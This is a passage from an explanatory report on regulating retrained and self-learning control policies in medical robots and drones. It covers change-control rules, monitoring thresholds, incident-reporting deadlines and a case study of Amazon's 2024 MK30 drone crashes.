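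The guidance gives six example scenarios, none of which involves a surgical robot. The closest to a control application is software for ventilator settings. The FDA encourages early discussion of plans for high-risk devices, and a company making a surgical arm with a learned control policy would need that discussion. The main difficulty would be persuading the agency that a short list of tests can catch side effects anywhere in the operating domain.

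### Design changes in aviation

For aircraft with a type certificate, US and European rules divide design changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength, reliability or airworthiness. Any other change is major and needs closer review. A retrained flight policy would be hard to classify as minor because the developer can't easily show that the effects of retraining are limited.

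Under DO-178C, engineers analyse which requirements, code and tests a software change affects, then repeat the relevant work. When retraining changes all of a policy's weights, this analysis gives no good reason to skip any of the policy's tests. It can still save work on the components around the policy, such as an independent monitor whose code and assumptions haven't changed.

The inspection drones have no type certificate. In Europe, their operator must apply for an updated authorisation if it significantly changes the operation or the safety measures listed in the authorisation. The company should agree with the authority beforehand whether a retrained policy counts as such a change.

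### Learning during use

Regulators differ over policies that change themselves in service. EASA's proposal rules them out, and the FAA is starting with frozen models. The FDA's guidance on change control plans covers automatic updates to models, so a medical company could in principle ask for permission to use such a policy. The EU's AI Act also allows for systems that keep learning. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and included it in the original assessment.

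An arm that learned in the operating theatre would have to pass the modification protocol before using each new version, but it can't run bench tests on fresh specimens between patients. According to Imrie and colleagues, Bragg and Habli's outline of a safety argument for systems that keep learning relies on continuous monitoring and a safe fallback. The tissue arm has no fallback that is safe in every situation. The company would do better to collect data from hospitals, retrain in its own laboratory and release a frozen version once it has passed the protocol.

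### What to monitor and when to stop

Tests before approval can't cover every patient or wind condition, so the company has to keep checking the assumptions in its safety case. Regulators set no general numerical thresholds for suspending a learned controller, so the figures here are illustrative. They assume that hospitals use the arm 100 times a week.

| Signal | What a rise may mean | Investigate | Suspend the policy |
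|---|---|---|---|
| Filter interventions | The policy proposes unsafe actions more often | 35 in a week, against a usual 20 | Any intervention that fails to keep the limit |
| Takeovers | Surgeons see errors that the sensors miss | Twice the usual rate over 100 operations | Two with the same unexplained cause |
| Inputs outside the operating domain | Patients or equipment have changed | More than 2% of attempted uses | Any case where the policy starts anyway |
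| Incidents | A claim in the safety case may be false | Every near miss | One serious injury that the policy may have caused |

The first threshold, 35 interventions in a week, balances false alarms against missed increases in the intervention rate. If interventions are independent and average 20 a week, chance alone will produce a week with 35 or more about once in 13 years. If the true rate doubles, the count will reach 35 in about four weeks out of five.

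A fall in filter interventions or takeovers can also be a warning. Interventions may stop because a sensor has failed, and takeovers may become rare because surgeons have stopped watching. The company should count both per operation, separately for each hospital and software version. The logs should also record the moments before each event, as Imrie and colleagues recommend.

Suspending the policy causes relatively little disruption, because the surgeon can steer the third arm by hand as before. The company can therefore set low thresholds for suspending it.

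Monitoring can't replace evidence from before approval. If the arm injured an artery once in 1,000 operations instead of once in 50,000, it would injure five patients a year on average, the first after about ten weeks. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approving generative AI devices in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of the output. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

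Some events also trigger a legal duty to report:

| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Device manufacturer, United States | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
| Device manufacturer, European Union | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat |
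| Drone pilot under Part 107 | Serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to other property | 10 days |
| Operator of an uncertified drone, European Union | Death, serious injury, or an occurrence involving a crewed aircraft | 72 hours |

US rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the arm's specification requires the policy to keep the pull below 4 newtons, a pull of 4.5 is a malfunction even if the clutch prevents injury and no part is broken. Without a measurable limit, the company could more easily persuade itself that the event was normal behaviour.

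### Amazon's December 2024 test crashes

Amazon was testing new software when it lost the two MK30 delivery drones in Oregon on 16 December 2024. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to its pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres) it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, the second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Nobody was hurt.

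The NTSB found that the probable cause was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of engine power, according to the copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the drones had wrongly determined that they were on the ground.

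The trigger for the false reading is less clear. Bloomberg attributed it to rain, citing NTSB documents. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The finding about the software update is official, but the rain explanation, which many outlets repeated, is doubtful.

The case was a failure of change control regardless of the weather. The update affected how the drone measured its height, but the damage came from a different function, which stops the motors after landing. When analysing the change, engineers should have identified every function that uses the altitude reading. They could then have replayed recorded descents through the new software to check that it never stopped the motors in mid-air.

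An earlier hardware change may have made the drones more vulnerable. Three unnamed people told Bloomberg that the previous model, the MK27, had two metal switches underneath that closed on touchdown. One of these people said the MK27 registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, so a false laser reading alone wouldn't have been enough. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. The company called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the crashes. It also said it had found ways to replicate the switches and now uses several sensor inputs. The FAA approved Amazon's changes, including those to altitude sensing, on 12 March 2025.

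Amazon tested the update at a closed range, so its failure destroyed drones instead of endangering customers. But the second drone was still flying with the same fault four minutes after the first fell. A rule that grounds every drone with the same software after an unexplained loss would have helped only if it took effect within those four minutes and specified what drones already in the air should do. An order to land could have triggered the same shutdown, so the company would need a fallback that doesn't use the new altitude software, such as holding position until a pilot has checked the height another way.

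Amazon paused customer deliveries in January 2025 because dust could disturb its drones' altitude sensor. When it announced that deliveries would return, it wrote that it "hadn't encountered any actual safety issues in flights" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It may have meant only issues with dust, or only customer flights. However, the loss of two test drones to a false altitude reading is directly relevant to a safety case, whatever caused the reading.

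More recent events show why a company should group incidents by how they happened as well as by how much damage they did. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a delivery. Amazon reported the event, and the NTSB judged it too minor to investigate. *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 another MK30 struck a fibre-optic cable and a garage during take-off in a Detroit suburb, then became entangled in power lines. The FAA is investigating, and Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that the NTSB is too. Investigators haven't established whether the two events share a cause. The Waco event would have ranked near the bottom of a log sorted by damage, but grouping by mechanism would have recorded it as a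 failure to avoid a thin cable on take-off, a year before the Detroit event.
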